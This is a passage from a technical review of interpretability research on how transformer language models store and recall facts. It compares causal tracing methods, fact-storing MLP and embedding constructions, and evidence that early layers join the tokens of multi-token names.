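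The width of this MLP is three times the number of subjects times the number of answers, so a thousand of each would require three million neurons. Huang and colleagues note that if embeddings may overlap, a smaller construction exists whose parameter count is nearly proportional to the number of subject-relation pairs. In both versions, the MLP grows with the number of facts. A second name for Marie Curie would count as another subject and need its own neurons, even if its answers were the same as the first name's.

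The construction is a poor match for the early site in one respect. Its key combines the subject with the relation, and the relation isn't available at "le" when the question follows the name. The model would have to either retrieve the tower's city, architect and height together at "le" or delay the lookup until the end of the prompt. Huang and colleagues also built the memory by hand so that they could study how attention learns to use it. They report similar attention patterns with a pretrained MLP, but their proof shows only that such a memory is possible.

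### Facts in the embeddings

The MLP can be much smaller if the embeddings already contain the facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, divide a subject's embedding into blocks, one for each relation:

embedding of a subject = [birthplace | occupation | native language | …]

Each block holds a vector for the answer. The relation in the prompt determines which block the MLP lets through and which it suppresses. The MLP acts as a general selector and doesn't need to contain any fact about a particular person.

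With N subjects and R relations, the construction needs an embedding of length 6R log N + 1 and an MLP whose width grows in proportion to R log N. Going from a thousand subjects to a million only doubles log N. The facts still take up space, since every subject has its own row in the embedding table. The construction uses about as many parameters in total as earlier ones, but the part of the network that has to run for every token is smaller.

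Ravfogel and colleagues call this form of memory geometric because subjects with related facts get related embeddings. It is still a lookup in the embedding table, keyed by token, so a second token for the same person would need its own row with the same facts in it.

They tested whether ordinary training finds such a solution. Their models had one layer and learned random assignments of answers to 4,096 subjects under 2 to 16 relations. With learned embeddings, the models memorised every fact once the embeddings had at least 128 dimensions. With random embeddings that stayed fixed during training, the models needed at least 512 dimensions for 16 relations. A simple linear map for each relation recovered the answers almost perfectly from the learned embeddings but did no better than chance on the fixed ones.

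Models with learned embeddings and models with fixed ones also made different mistakes when the embeddings were too small. With learned embeddings, 78% to 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. We would expect this if the selector can't fully separate the blocks. When the two kinds of model were equally accurate, these errors made up 84% of the total with learned embeddings and 39% with fixed ones.

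### Changing the facts while the MLP stays frozen

A linear map can find facts in an embedding whether or not the MLP uses them, so Ravfogel and colleagues changed the facts without retraining the MLP. After training, they froze the model and drew a completely new set of random facts. They then computed new subject embeddings from the linear maps they had already fitted. If W places the maps for all relations side by side and W⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, the new embedding is

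new embedding = (vectors for the new answers, side by side) × W⁺

so that applying W to it returns the new answers as closely as possible.

The frozen MLP was substantially accurate on facts it had not been trained on. An MLP that had memorised the old facts could not have produced the new ones, so the MLP in these models had learned to select an answer from whatever the embedding contained.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues made the opposite exchange in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025). They placed a frozen MLP that stores a set of facts inside a one-layer transformer and trained the transformer to find a key token among irrelevant ones and output its value. Then they replaced the MLP with another that stores different facts. If the transformer outputs the new facts, it is using the MLP as a lookup table and hasn't memorised the original facts in its attention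 weights. They found that the replacement works under certain conditions, including removing the residual connections and fixing two of the attention matrices. A small transformer can evidently work either way, depending on how it is set up.

Neither experiment can distinguish a token key from an entity key, because both give each subject only one name, which is a single token. The random facts also lack the regularities of real ones, such as the link between a French title and a death in France.

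Ravfogel and colleagues therefore looked for the same structure in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They trained linear probes on the state at the last subject token to predict the output vector for the answer's first token. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For facts about people, the score was 0.44 at layer 0 and 0.69 at the best layer. The best layers were usually 50% to 80% of the way through the model.

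At layer 0, the state contains only the last piece of the person's name, so 0.44 is surprisingly high. A surname can hint at a nationality or a language, and a probe can also score higher by favouring common answers. The rise in higher layers shows that answers become easier to read there, but not that the models use them in this form. Ravfogel and colleagues say that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational.

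### Two replies to the simple reading

If the embeddings of name tokens held the facts, they should already encode many attributes of the subject. Geva and colleagues found few in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, especially after averaging the embeddings over a whole name. Their measure uses the vocabulary projection, which can miss what a trained probe finds, but the newer probes also do much better above layer 0. These results count against a lookup in the embedding table alone, but the early MLP layers could still look up facts using the combined tokens as the key. Ravfogel and colleagues allow for something similar, suggesting that the geometric structure for multi-token names may form in intermediate layers.

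The other reply is that a lookup keyed to tokens can still produce a state that other names also produce. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" might have separate entries in the early layers that write the same vector, and higher layers might then attach the facts to that vector. Even the toothache example is compatible with this, because it shows only that "toothache" and "tooth pain" have different keys at the layer ROME edits. Their states could still converge in a higher layer.

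Sharing one entity state among several names would save space. If an organisation has three names and twenty facts, a separate list of facts for each name needs sixty entries. A shared state needs twenty-three, with three linking the names to the state and twenty linking the state to the facts. A subject with only one name offers no saving, since a direct list needs twenty entries and going through a separate entity state needs twenty-one. The same model might therefore use a shared state for the FBI and a direct token lookup for an obscure theologian known by only one name.

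## How far the pattern depends on the way it is measured

All three interpretations are based on the same peak at the last subject token, so it matters how much of that peak comes from the model rather than the method. In 2022, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject, scored recovery by probability and restored ten MLP outputs at a time. Zhang and Nanda varied all three choices in 2023, mainly in GPT-2 XL. The peak in the middle MLP layers nearly vanished when they replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, and the lead of the last subject token over earlier ones shrank when they changed how they scored recovery.

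### Noise against a replaced subject

Replacing a subject requires paired prompts. Zhang and Nanda took 145 pairs from the datasets of Meng and colleagues, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, here "Paris" and "Kyoto", and each serves in turn as the clean prompt and as the replacement. GPT-2 XL gives the right answer an average probability of 49.0%, well above the 27.0% in the original sample. The 49.0% figure is labeled as probability in the appendix but as accuracy in the main text.

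Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time, produced a clear peak around layer 16 when the subject was corrupted with noise, close to the original peak. No such peak stood out when the subject was replaced instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise, and the gap appeared in both probability and logit difference. GPT-2 Large showed the same contrast.

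Noise of this strength destroys nearly everything the name conveys, including what kind of thing it refers to. But if the experimenter swaps the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, the prompt still refers to a famous monument in a European capital. Restoring a state after the swap can therefore help recover the original answer only by supplying information that distinguishes the two buildings.

Part of the noise peak may therefore reflect general information such as "landmark" or "European" rather than the link to Paris. That would fit the early neurons that Geva and colleagues found in 2023, many of which promoted words for a kind of person or thing. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" largely cancels anything that makes both cities more likely, and on that measure the peak was still much higher with noise.

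Replacing the subject also introduces support for a competing answer. When the prompt names the Colosseum, the token embeddings, the attention outputs and all the MLP layers outside the restored window still favour Rome, and the five restored MLP outputs have to outweigh them. Noise doesn't consistently favour another answer in this way. Some of the gap between the two methods may come from this competition, so the factor of two to five doesn't measure how much noise exaggerates the early site.

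### Why noise may disrupt the model

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise, besides removing information, gives the layers above inputs unlike any in training. During training, every input position holds the embedding of a real token, but strong noise turns that embedding into a vector that belongs to no token. The layers' behaviour on such inputs may be weak evidence of how they process ordinary names.

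The evidence for this comes from a different task and a smaller model, GPT-2 Small. In a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the correct next word is "Mary", and certain attention heads at the last token copy the name. In the original sentences, these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads attended to "John" instead, because "John" was now the correct answer. When the researchers instead added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

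Another group of heads, in earlier layers, normally directs the copying heads to the right name. When a name had been replaced, restoring the outputs of those earlier heads brought the logit difference back to 1.04, on a scale where 1 is the clean value. When noise had been added instead, the same restoration brought it back to only 0.49, evidently because the noise had damaged other parts of the mechanism as well.

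Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They think noise could conceivably produce unreliable or illusory results, but they don't claim that the noise results for factual recall are illusory or overly inflated. Noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as adding noise to them did. Zhang and Nanda still recommend replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists, falling back on noise when names of equal token length are hard to find.

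### Probability against logit difference

The choice of score mainly affects how the last subject token compares with earlier ones. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every position, added up the effects over all layers, and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the subject tokens in the middle of the name:

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
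|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle of the name has a larger total than its last token. A made-up example shows how the choice of metric can make this much difference. Suppose the damaged model gives "Seattle" a probability of 1%. If restoring one state raises the raw score of "Seattle" by 1 and leaves all other scores unchanged, the probability rises to 2.7%. If restoring another state raises the score by 4, the probability rises to about 36%. The second effect is four times as large in raw scores and about twenty times as large in percentage points. Compared with probability, the logit difference therefore gives more weight to positions that contribute a little and less to the one position where restoration nearly brings the answer back.

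Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference because it is largely unaffected by components that raise every candidate answer's logit equally, and because it can reveal components that work against the right answer. Probability may not reveal the latter, since a probability already close to zero can hardly fall further.

The ratios are higher with a replaced subject than with noise on both scores. The change that flattened the peak across layers thus increased the lead of the last subject token across positions. This suggests that the two halves of the usual description of the early site don't stand or fall together. The importance of the last subject token survives the change of corruption, while the concentration in middle-layer MLPs is much less secure. (The totals also include the first three layers, where restoring MLP outputs in GPT-2 has a large effect on almost any task, so they don't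 measure the early site alone.)

Experiments that add no noise also support the importance of the last subject token. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention in ordinary prompts, they found that this token supplied most of the subject information. Meng and colleagues' edits also worked best at that token on average. But the severing experiment, the best evidence that the middle MLP layers are needed, depends on noise.

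The last subject token's smaller lead under the logit difference indicates that earlier tokens in the name contribute too, but their effect may or may not pass through the last one. For example, an MLP output restored at "Space" can reach the end of the prompt directly, or it can first help the model assemble the name at "le".

### One layer or a window of layers

Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together gives a higher peak than restoring each layer alone and adding up the effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave a fairly weak peak, at layer 15.

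They offer two possible reasons for the excess. Restoring a whole window may stop damaged information from passing through those layers, which restoring one layer can't do. Or several layers may together carry out a step that none can perform alone. The first would be a side effect of the method. The second fits the 2026 finding by Hochman and colleagues that recalling a fact usually takes several processing steps. The size of the excess doesn't show which is responsible.

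The layer where a trace peaks is a poor guide to where a particular fact is stored. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the peak for the Eiffel Tower's location is at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt. The prompts with peaks at layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the causal mask makes the clean states at the name identical for both. If both peaks lie at the name, the difference must come from the noise or from what the model does with the name later.

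### What the original checks cover

Meng and colleagues' standard noise has the same strength in every direction. They also tested uniform noise and noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings. Both produced smaller effects that were still large enough to trace, and the researchers concluded that their results were robust under different noise settings.

These tests answer the objection that the pattern depends on one arbitrary kind of noise, but not Zhang and Nanda's objection, because adding noise with realistic statistics to an embedding still gives a vector that matches no token. Their test with an extra damaged token doesn't answer that objection either, since it dealt only with the position of the peak.

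Meng and colleagues also compared their traces with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how sensitive a prediction is to each hidden state by adding up gradients along a path of inputs. Its maps of the same prompts were scattered and highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that causal tracing is more informative, but it could also be read as a second method failing to find the pattern.

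None of these checks replaced the subject with another one or measured the logit difference. Meng and colleagues also did not test whether restoring ten layers together inflates the peak.

### Other measurements in newer models

Gradient methods have since found both sites. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used one that is closer to causal tracing. They multiplied the gradient at each MLP and attention output by the difference between its clean and damaged values, which estimates how much restoring that output would change the prediction. They scored predictions with the KL divergence, which compares the model's whole next-token distribution with that of the clean run.

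Venhoff and colleagues applied this method to language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using 100 correctly answered questions for each model. In every model, early MLP and attention layers mattered at the subject's tokens, and middle-to-late layers mattered at the end of the prompt. The method scores each layer separately, so the early site appears even without a window of layers. But they still damaged the subject with noise, and they combined the scores for all of its tokens, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the last subject token.

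*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* supplements its noise traces with two other methods. Multiplying activations by gradients identified the same token and layers, and knocking out MLP outputs confirmed that the early-to-middle layers matter at the last subject token. The knockout is the more useful check here because it does not require corrupting the subject.

Researchers have continued to run experiments with replaced subjects, but these mostly measure the effect of restoring whole hidden states. Sen Sharma and colleagues used this method in 2024 to find both the early and late sites in Mamba. Restoring a whole hidden state replaces everything the model has accumulated at that token, so less information from the replacement subject remains to counteract it than when only a few MLP outputs are restored. The Mamba result supports the two sites but doesn't show whether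 a middle-layer MLP peak would persist in a transformer when the subject is replaced.

Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, swapped subject representations between prompts, including prompts about different relations. According to *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the swap had largely the same effect as changing the name in the text, and the subject's effects were in the early and middle layers.

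Chen and colleagues followed Zhang and Nanda in replacing entities with others of equal token length, in Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. In one example, they replaced SLIB, a piece of software, with JDeveloper, which shifted the model's prediction from "Java" towards "Oracle Corporation" in a question about the developer. They recorded how the same replacement changed the hidden states halfway up the model in two questions about the software's programming language. They then added that change to the hidden states for the developer question and measured how much of the shift it reproduced.

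Over 35 groups of questions, the transferred change reduced the error, relative to predicting no shift, by 45% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 49% in Llama-3.2-1B and 22% in Gemma-2-2B. A change in the states at the entity's name can thus partly carry over to a different question. The reduction shrank as the intervention moved further from the input, without a peak in the middle layers. This doesn't conflict with a causal trace, because changing all of the entity's tokens near the input is almost the same as changing the name.

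The Gemma figure depends heavily on an apparently minor choice. Chen and colleagues initially left out the special token that Gemma normally receives at the start of a text. When they put it back, the transferred change removed at least 58% of the error. Geva and colleagues had encountered a related problem with the first position of a prompt.

### Averages that mix recall with guessing

Even with perfect measurement, the average trace over correct answers would be ambiguous if some answers come from recall and others from heuristics or lucky guesses. In 2024, Saynova and colleagues sorted predictions of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B into four kinds and traced each kind separately.

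To count as exact recall, a prediction had to be correct and appear among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt. The subject also needed more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views, the measure of popularity. To rule out simpler explanations, three filters excluded a prediction if the answer overlapped with the subject's name, if it was linked to the name's apparent origin, or if the model would also give it with "he" or "it" in place of the name.

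The heuristics examples were predictions about invented subjects, which the model couldn't know, that were just as consistent but triggered one of the filters. Guesses were predictions about little-known subjects that the model made for only one rewording. The fourth kind, generic language modelling, used the openings of ordinary Wikipedia sentences where the next word wasn't a name or number.

| Kind of prediction | Example prompt | GPT-2 XL's completion | Where restoration has the largest effect |
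|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore | Middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token |
| Heuristic | Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of | Japan | No position stands out |
| Guess | Sonar Kollektiv originated in | Russia | Late layers at the last prompt token |
| Generic | Nara also enjoyed success in | the | Late layers at the last prompt token |

Saynova and colleagues found a clear early peak only for exact recall. When they traced a mixture with about a third each of exact recall, heuristics and guesses, the average also showed the early-site and late-site pattern, even though two thirds of the predictions were of kinds that don't show it on their own. Without normalisation, exact recall dominated the average. When they expressed each effect as a share of the probability lost to the noise, so that every prompt counted equally, the early peak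 became weaker. Results from the Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

The original data contain such a mixture. Of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that Geva and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL, Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 as possible heuristics. Only about 478 were unflagged and had a reasonably popular subject. For 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely, perhaps because the wording revealed the answer. For another 37, noise lowered the answer's probability by less than 40%. One of these is about which sport someone plays and contains the word "ice", which makes "hockey" easy to guess. Eight prompts contain "not" and count as correct although they state the opposite of the fact.

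Attention knockout also gave different results for the four kinds. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text, but did not lower it for heuristics. The 60% drop that Geva and colleagues measured in 2023 lies between the figures for exact recall and guesses, as it would if their prompts combined the two.

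This result makes it less likely that the average early-site peak comes mainly from crude associations, such as a link between a Japanese-sounding name and Japan. If it did, the heuristic prompts should show the peak clearly, and they don't. The result isn't evidence for or against a lookup keyed to a complete token sequence, because the model could have learned such an entry for "Thomas Ong" just as easily as an abstract representation of him.

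Saynova and colleagues found questionable cases in their categories that the filters had missed. The invented subjects are also unfamiliar to the model, so the comparison changes both the familiarity of the name and the way the model reaches its answer. The 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 different facts, many of them in several wordings.

Confidence is a further complication. Within each category, low-probability predictions gave different traces from high-probability ones, with larger effects at the last prompt token.

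Late MLP effects alone don't show that a model is guessing. For questions with several correct answers, *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found strong MLP effects at the subject in early layers and again at the last prompt token in late layers. Attention effects peaked in the middle layers. The late MLPs may raise the probability of an answer by using the subject information that attention has delivered.

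### Reciting a phrase and recalling a fact

GPT-2 XL can also complete text without using a fact about any subject. It predicts "encyclopedia" after "From Wikipedia, the free" and "uk" after ".co." because these exact strings appeared many times in its training data. A comparison of about 40 prompts shows that the traces of such memorised strings differ from those of facts like the capital of Wales. The experiment corrupted one token in each prompt with noise, then restored hidden states at that token and at the end of the prompt.

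In all cases, the effective position moved from the damaged token to the last one as the restoration moved up the layers. The depth of this handover varied:

| Kind of text | Approximate layers of the handover |
|---|---|
| Strings that aren't ordinary English, such as "TCP/IP" | 7–13 |
| Stock English phrases | 15–22 |
| Facts | 25–35 |

The range for facts includes layer 32, where the attention effect at the late site peaks in the original trace. In the fact prompts, the last token also attended to the damaged token at somewhat higher layers than in the memorised strings. Making the noise moderately stronger or weaker didn't change the order.

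The handover comes later for facts than for memorised strings, which are the clearest case of token-keyed lookup. This is weak evidence that facts require something richer, because the sample is small and the memorised strings were generally easier for the model to complete. The strings also contain no question. After ".co.", the model can use the preceding tokens at once, but after "The capital city of Wales is called" it has to combine the country with the request for a capital. That extra step could delay the handover even if the model looked up everything it knows about Wales from the token "Wales".

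## Whether early layers join name tokens or retrieve facts

A model can need an early layer to recall a fact even if that layer doesn't store the fact. Neither causal tracing nor the severing experiment shows whether the MLP layers at "le" retrieve "Seattle" or only help the model recognise the name, after which other components supply the city. Detokenization, the joining of a name's tokens, could therefore explain some or all of the early site.

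### From neurons for split words to a stage of processing

The term "detokenization" comes from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who found neurons in the early layers of a language model they had trained that fire on the last token of a multi-token word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes other neurons from that study that fired at the end of famous people's names, compound words or LaTeX commands. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which reached the model as "Libert" and "arian". In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the Pythia models that each respond to several unrelated strings, among them "Bloomington" and "researchgate".

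A neuron that fires at the end of "Libertarian" shows that the model has detected the word. The model could then add a marker for that word to the hidden state, or it could add related concepts like "politics" and "party", which would already count as retrieving facts.

In 2024, Lad and colleagues generalized from these cases to the whole model, proposing that inference happens in several stages. In the first stage, they suggested, the early layers use nearby tokens to turn word pieces into coherent entities. Later layers would then work with an internal vocabulary of words and names that is much larger than the list of tokens.

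### Erased tokens and recovered words

If early layers replace the tokens of a name with a representation of the whole, the separate tokens should become harder to read from the hidden state. Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. For each layer, they trained linear probes on about 428,000 tokens of ordinary text to identify the current token, the three before it and the next one. They then applied the probes to CounterFact prompts that the models complete correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b).

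In the early layers, the probes at the last subject token quickly became unable to identify that token or the ones before it. This didn't happen at earlier tokens of the same names. In "Star Wars", for instance, the probes at "Wars" would soon fail to identify either "Star" or "Wars". The same thing happened with names in Wikipedia articles and with ordinary words that the tokenizer splits. Feucht and colleagues call this effect token erasure and regard it as a sign of a process that forms a single unit of meaning.

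They also tried to find multi-token words and names by searching text for sequences that show strong erasure. Of the sequences they recovered from Wikipedia, 44.9% were multi-token words or names in Llama-2-7b, but only 5% were in Llama-3-8b. The method also missed most of the words and names in the text. So although erasure is clear on average, it is a poor way to detect individual units.

It also doesn't show what replaces the tokens. A state filled with facts about *Star Wars* could obscure the two tokens as much as a state that represents only the title. Feucht and colleagues compare the drop with the subject enrichment that Geva and colleagues described. Feucht's team tested only names that the models knew. Testing invented names would help distinguish these cases, since a model has no facts to add to them.

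Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tried to recover the whole word from the state at its last token, mainly in Llama2-7B. They split single-token words such as "cats" into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", then checked which token embedding was closest to the state at the last piece. By layer 15, it was the embedding of the original word in more than 80% of cases. When they misspelt the words instead of splitting them, the figure was about 40%.

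Most long words have no such embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the state at the word's last token into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word from that single vector in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the word. These words may be missing from the model's internal vocabulary, as Kaplan and colleagues suggest, or the prompt may fail for them.

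This result means that erasure can't be a complete loss of information about the tokens. In the same model, the state still contains enough information to spell most words, even in layers where the probes are already getting worse at recovering the separate tokens. The spelling must survive in a form that probes trained on ordinary text can't decode.

Kaplan and colleagues also linked the joining of tokens to MLP layers. For 70% of misspelt words, the output of some MLP layer matched the correct word, usually a few layers before the hidden state did. They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs at "ing" that matched the whole word. This affected only about 5% of the layers, but it cut recovery of the word from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

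They repeated the removal while asking for the capitals of countries, which connects joining with factual recall:

| Country's name in the prompt | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|
| One token | 95% |
| Split into two tokens | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, MLP outputs that match the country's name removed | 41% |

Much of the model's success with split names thus depends on a few MLP outputs that resemble the country's name, as the joining account predicts. A causal trace of these prompts would show a large effect at those layers, and one might wrongly conclude that they store capitals.

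But removing an MLP output removes everything in it, and the output that most resembles "France" may also partly encode "Paris". Repeating the removal on names that the model receives as one token would help separate joining from retrieval, because these names have no pieces to join. If recall of capitals fell just as far, the outputs would have to contribute something besides joining. Kaplan and colleagues report results for single-token names, but only without the removal.

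### A name resolved layer by layer

*Patchscopes* follows a long name, "Diana, Princess of Wales", through the lowest layers of Vicuna 13B, a chat model from 2023. After each layer, the researchers took the hidden state at "Wales" and inserted it into another prompt that led the model to describe what the state represented. With states from the lowest layers, the model described the country of Wales. With states from a few layers higher, it described the title Princess of Wales, and with the state from layer 6, it described Diana.

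The state at "Wales" appears to take in the name from right to left. In another example, "Alexander the Great", the model first gave Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and then Alexander. Before "Alexander" affects it, the state at "Great" seems to reflect other familiar phrases that contain the word.

As the paper points out, the model keeps computing after the insertion and can add information that the inserted state didn't contain. Suppose the model mentions Diana's marriage to Prince Charles when it receives the state from layer 6. That state might already contain the fact of the marriage, or it might contain just enough to identify Diana, in which case the model retrieved the fact while processing the second prompt. The method can therefore show by which layer a name is recognisable, but not when the model retrieves a fact.

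### How attention and MLP layers join two pieces

Before an MLP layer at "Wales" can respond to the whole name, attention has to bring in the other words. Kamoda and colleagues showed that the very first attention layer of GPT-2 (the smallest version, with 12 layers) has a tendency to do this. They worked from the weights alone, without running any text through the model. Each head scores an earlier token j for the current token i, and the score splits into six terms. Leaving out some scaling, these are

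score = e(i)We(j) + p(i)Wp(j) + p(i)We(j) + e(i)Wp(j) + be(j) + bp(j)

where e is a token's embedding, p is the embedding of its position, and W and b come from the head's weights. The term e(i)We(j) depends only on which two tokens meet, so it reveals which pairs a head favours regardless of where they stand in a text.

For the token "iens", one head gives its two highest scores in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to " sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens" with it. For "Jackson", it ranks "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" highest. Averaged over the vocabulary, the head's scores separate tokens that often precede the current one from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two terms that depend only on position add a preference for nearby tokens.

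These are associations between strings, formed before the model could represent Michael Jackson as a person. They show which tokens a head is likely to attend to, but not how later layers use the combination. Kamoda and colleagues also note that they can't yet explain how the head avoids joining words that are merely next to each other.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used pairs of artificially split words to separate the contribution of attention from that of the MLP. Each word also exists as a single token, so they could measure how similar the state at the last piece of the split word was to the state of the unsplit word, near the top of Llama2-7B. Similarity varied between words. It was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

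"Poor" and "error" both end in the piece "or", so any difference between them at that piece must come through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the result moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, copying the output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap. Typical similarity to the other word was 0.43 without the copy and 0.95 in the successful run, so copying this one vector raised it to about 0.71. The same copy in ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6.2% of the gap.

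They then compared words that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". In these pairs, attention brings nearly the same information to the last piece in both runs. Copying the layer 1 attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. So attention delivers a signal that depends on the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already present. The signal alone points only very weakly towards the finished word.

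Busigin and Pinter also argue that the MLP isn't looking words up in a table, because scaling its output up or down changes the result smoothly, without any threshold. This argument is weaker than the rest because they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it. Even a vector taken from a discrete table would have a gradual effect when scaled this way.

Longer words took more layers. The state at the last piece contained most of the necessary information by layer 2 for words of two pieces and by layer 6 for words of six. Pieces in the middle passed on information from the first one. The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested, from eight families, but the number of layers required depended on how a model represents positions. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, took one to five layers. Models that learn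 a separate vector for each position took five to ten, and their MLP contribution peaked around the middle of the network.

This difference resembles a known difference in the early site. GPT-2 XL has learned position vectors, and its MLP effect peaks around layer 17 of 48. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX use rotary encoding, and their MLP effects occur in much earlier layers. We would expect this if some of the early site's effect came from joining the name's tokens, but it is only a hint because the three models differ in other ways.

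All of these measurements concern words that the tokenizer would normally leave whole. Busigin and Pinter excluded rare words and proper names because the tokenizer always splits them, so there is no single-token version to compare with. They call it an open question whether the same two steps apply to such words. A name also differs from a split word in that its parts often mean something by themselves, as "Space" and "Princess" do, whereas the "err" in "error" hardly does.

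### Early attention in GPT-J

The split-word results are relevant to the unusually strong effect of early attention in GPT-J. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues thought this attention was assembling the subject's name, because the recovery hardly changed when they held the attention outputs at their damaged values in the severing experiment.

Their reading is plausible, but the severing experiment is weak evidence for it. The experimenter restores a clean state only at the last subject token, so for the Space Needle, "Space" and "Need" stay noisy. Attention at "le" can then read only damaged versions of them, whether or not the experimenter holds its output fixed. The test would probably have found no effect even if this attention is normally essential. It does count against the possibility that attention at "le" adds a fact by reading the state of "le" itself, because severing would have blocked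 that step.

Restoring an attention output from the clean run is more informative. It brings undamaged information about "Space" and "Need" to "le", much as copying a single attention output moved "error" towards "poor". If early layers join the name tokens, this restoration should have a strong effect in the lowest layers.

Position encoding might also explain why early attention is more visible in GPT-J than in GPT-2 XL. A transfer that takes one or two layers is easier to restore than one spread over eight. But the ten-layer windows in the GPT-2 XL trace should have covered most of a slow transfer too. Qwen and LLaMA models both use rotary encoding and still differ in their early attention effects, so position encoding can't be the whole explanation.

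The MLP results of the severing experiment are compatible with retrieval. In GPT-J, the recovery depended on MLP layers up to about layer 8. If GPT-J joins words as early as Llama2-7B does, it finishes joining two-token names well before layer 8, and its MLP layers still contribute to recall after that. Long names could account for some of this gap, since Diana's name did not become recognisable until layer 6 of a deeper model.

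### Athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding* by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), a series of posts from an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is the most detailed attempt to see what these MLP layers do. It studies how Pythia 2.8B performs a narrow task, recalling whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. The team kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. A first name or surname alone seldom determines the sport, so the model has to use both together.

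The Google DeepMind team removed parts of the model step by step to see which ones it needs to recall a sport from a name. Removing the attention layers from layer 2 upwards at the name tokens hardly affected how well the team could read the sport from the model's state there, but removing attention layer 0 or 1 severely impaired it. In the team's simplified version, attention in layers 0 and 1 therefore combines the name's tokens, and MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the result into a sport. An attention head in layer 16 later reads the sport from the last token of the name.

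This stripped-down version, which stops at layer 6, identified the sport for 85% of the athletes. For athletes with two-token names, the combined representation that enters layer 2 is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, and the sport is hard to read from that sum. Joining the tokens and retrieving the sport are therefore largely separate steps in this model, the first done by attention and the second by MLP layers.

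The remaining question is how five MLP layers map "Michael" plus "Jordan" to basketball. Researchers at Google DeepMind stated two hypotheses in a strong form so that experiments could refute them.

The simpler hypothesis has the model join the name in one step. Each relevant neuron would detect a combination of tokens by itself, as in

activity = max(0, [first name is Michael] + [surname is Jordan] − 1)

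which is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. The neuron would then write everything the model knows about him into the hidden state. This makes joining and retrieval a single event, and three results contradict it:

- The MLP layers should work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them did considerable damage, especially the connections from layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The researchers took nine facts about Michael Jordan, removed neurons one at a time and compared the effects. The effects on different facts were almost unrelated, except for two facts that both had years as answers.
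- The neurons that write the sport should detect the combination themselves. In the median case, only about 23% of their special response to the combination arose in the neuron's own nonlinear step. Earlier layers had supplied the rest.

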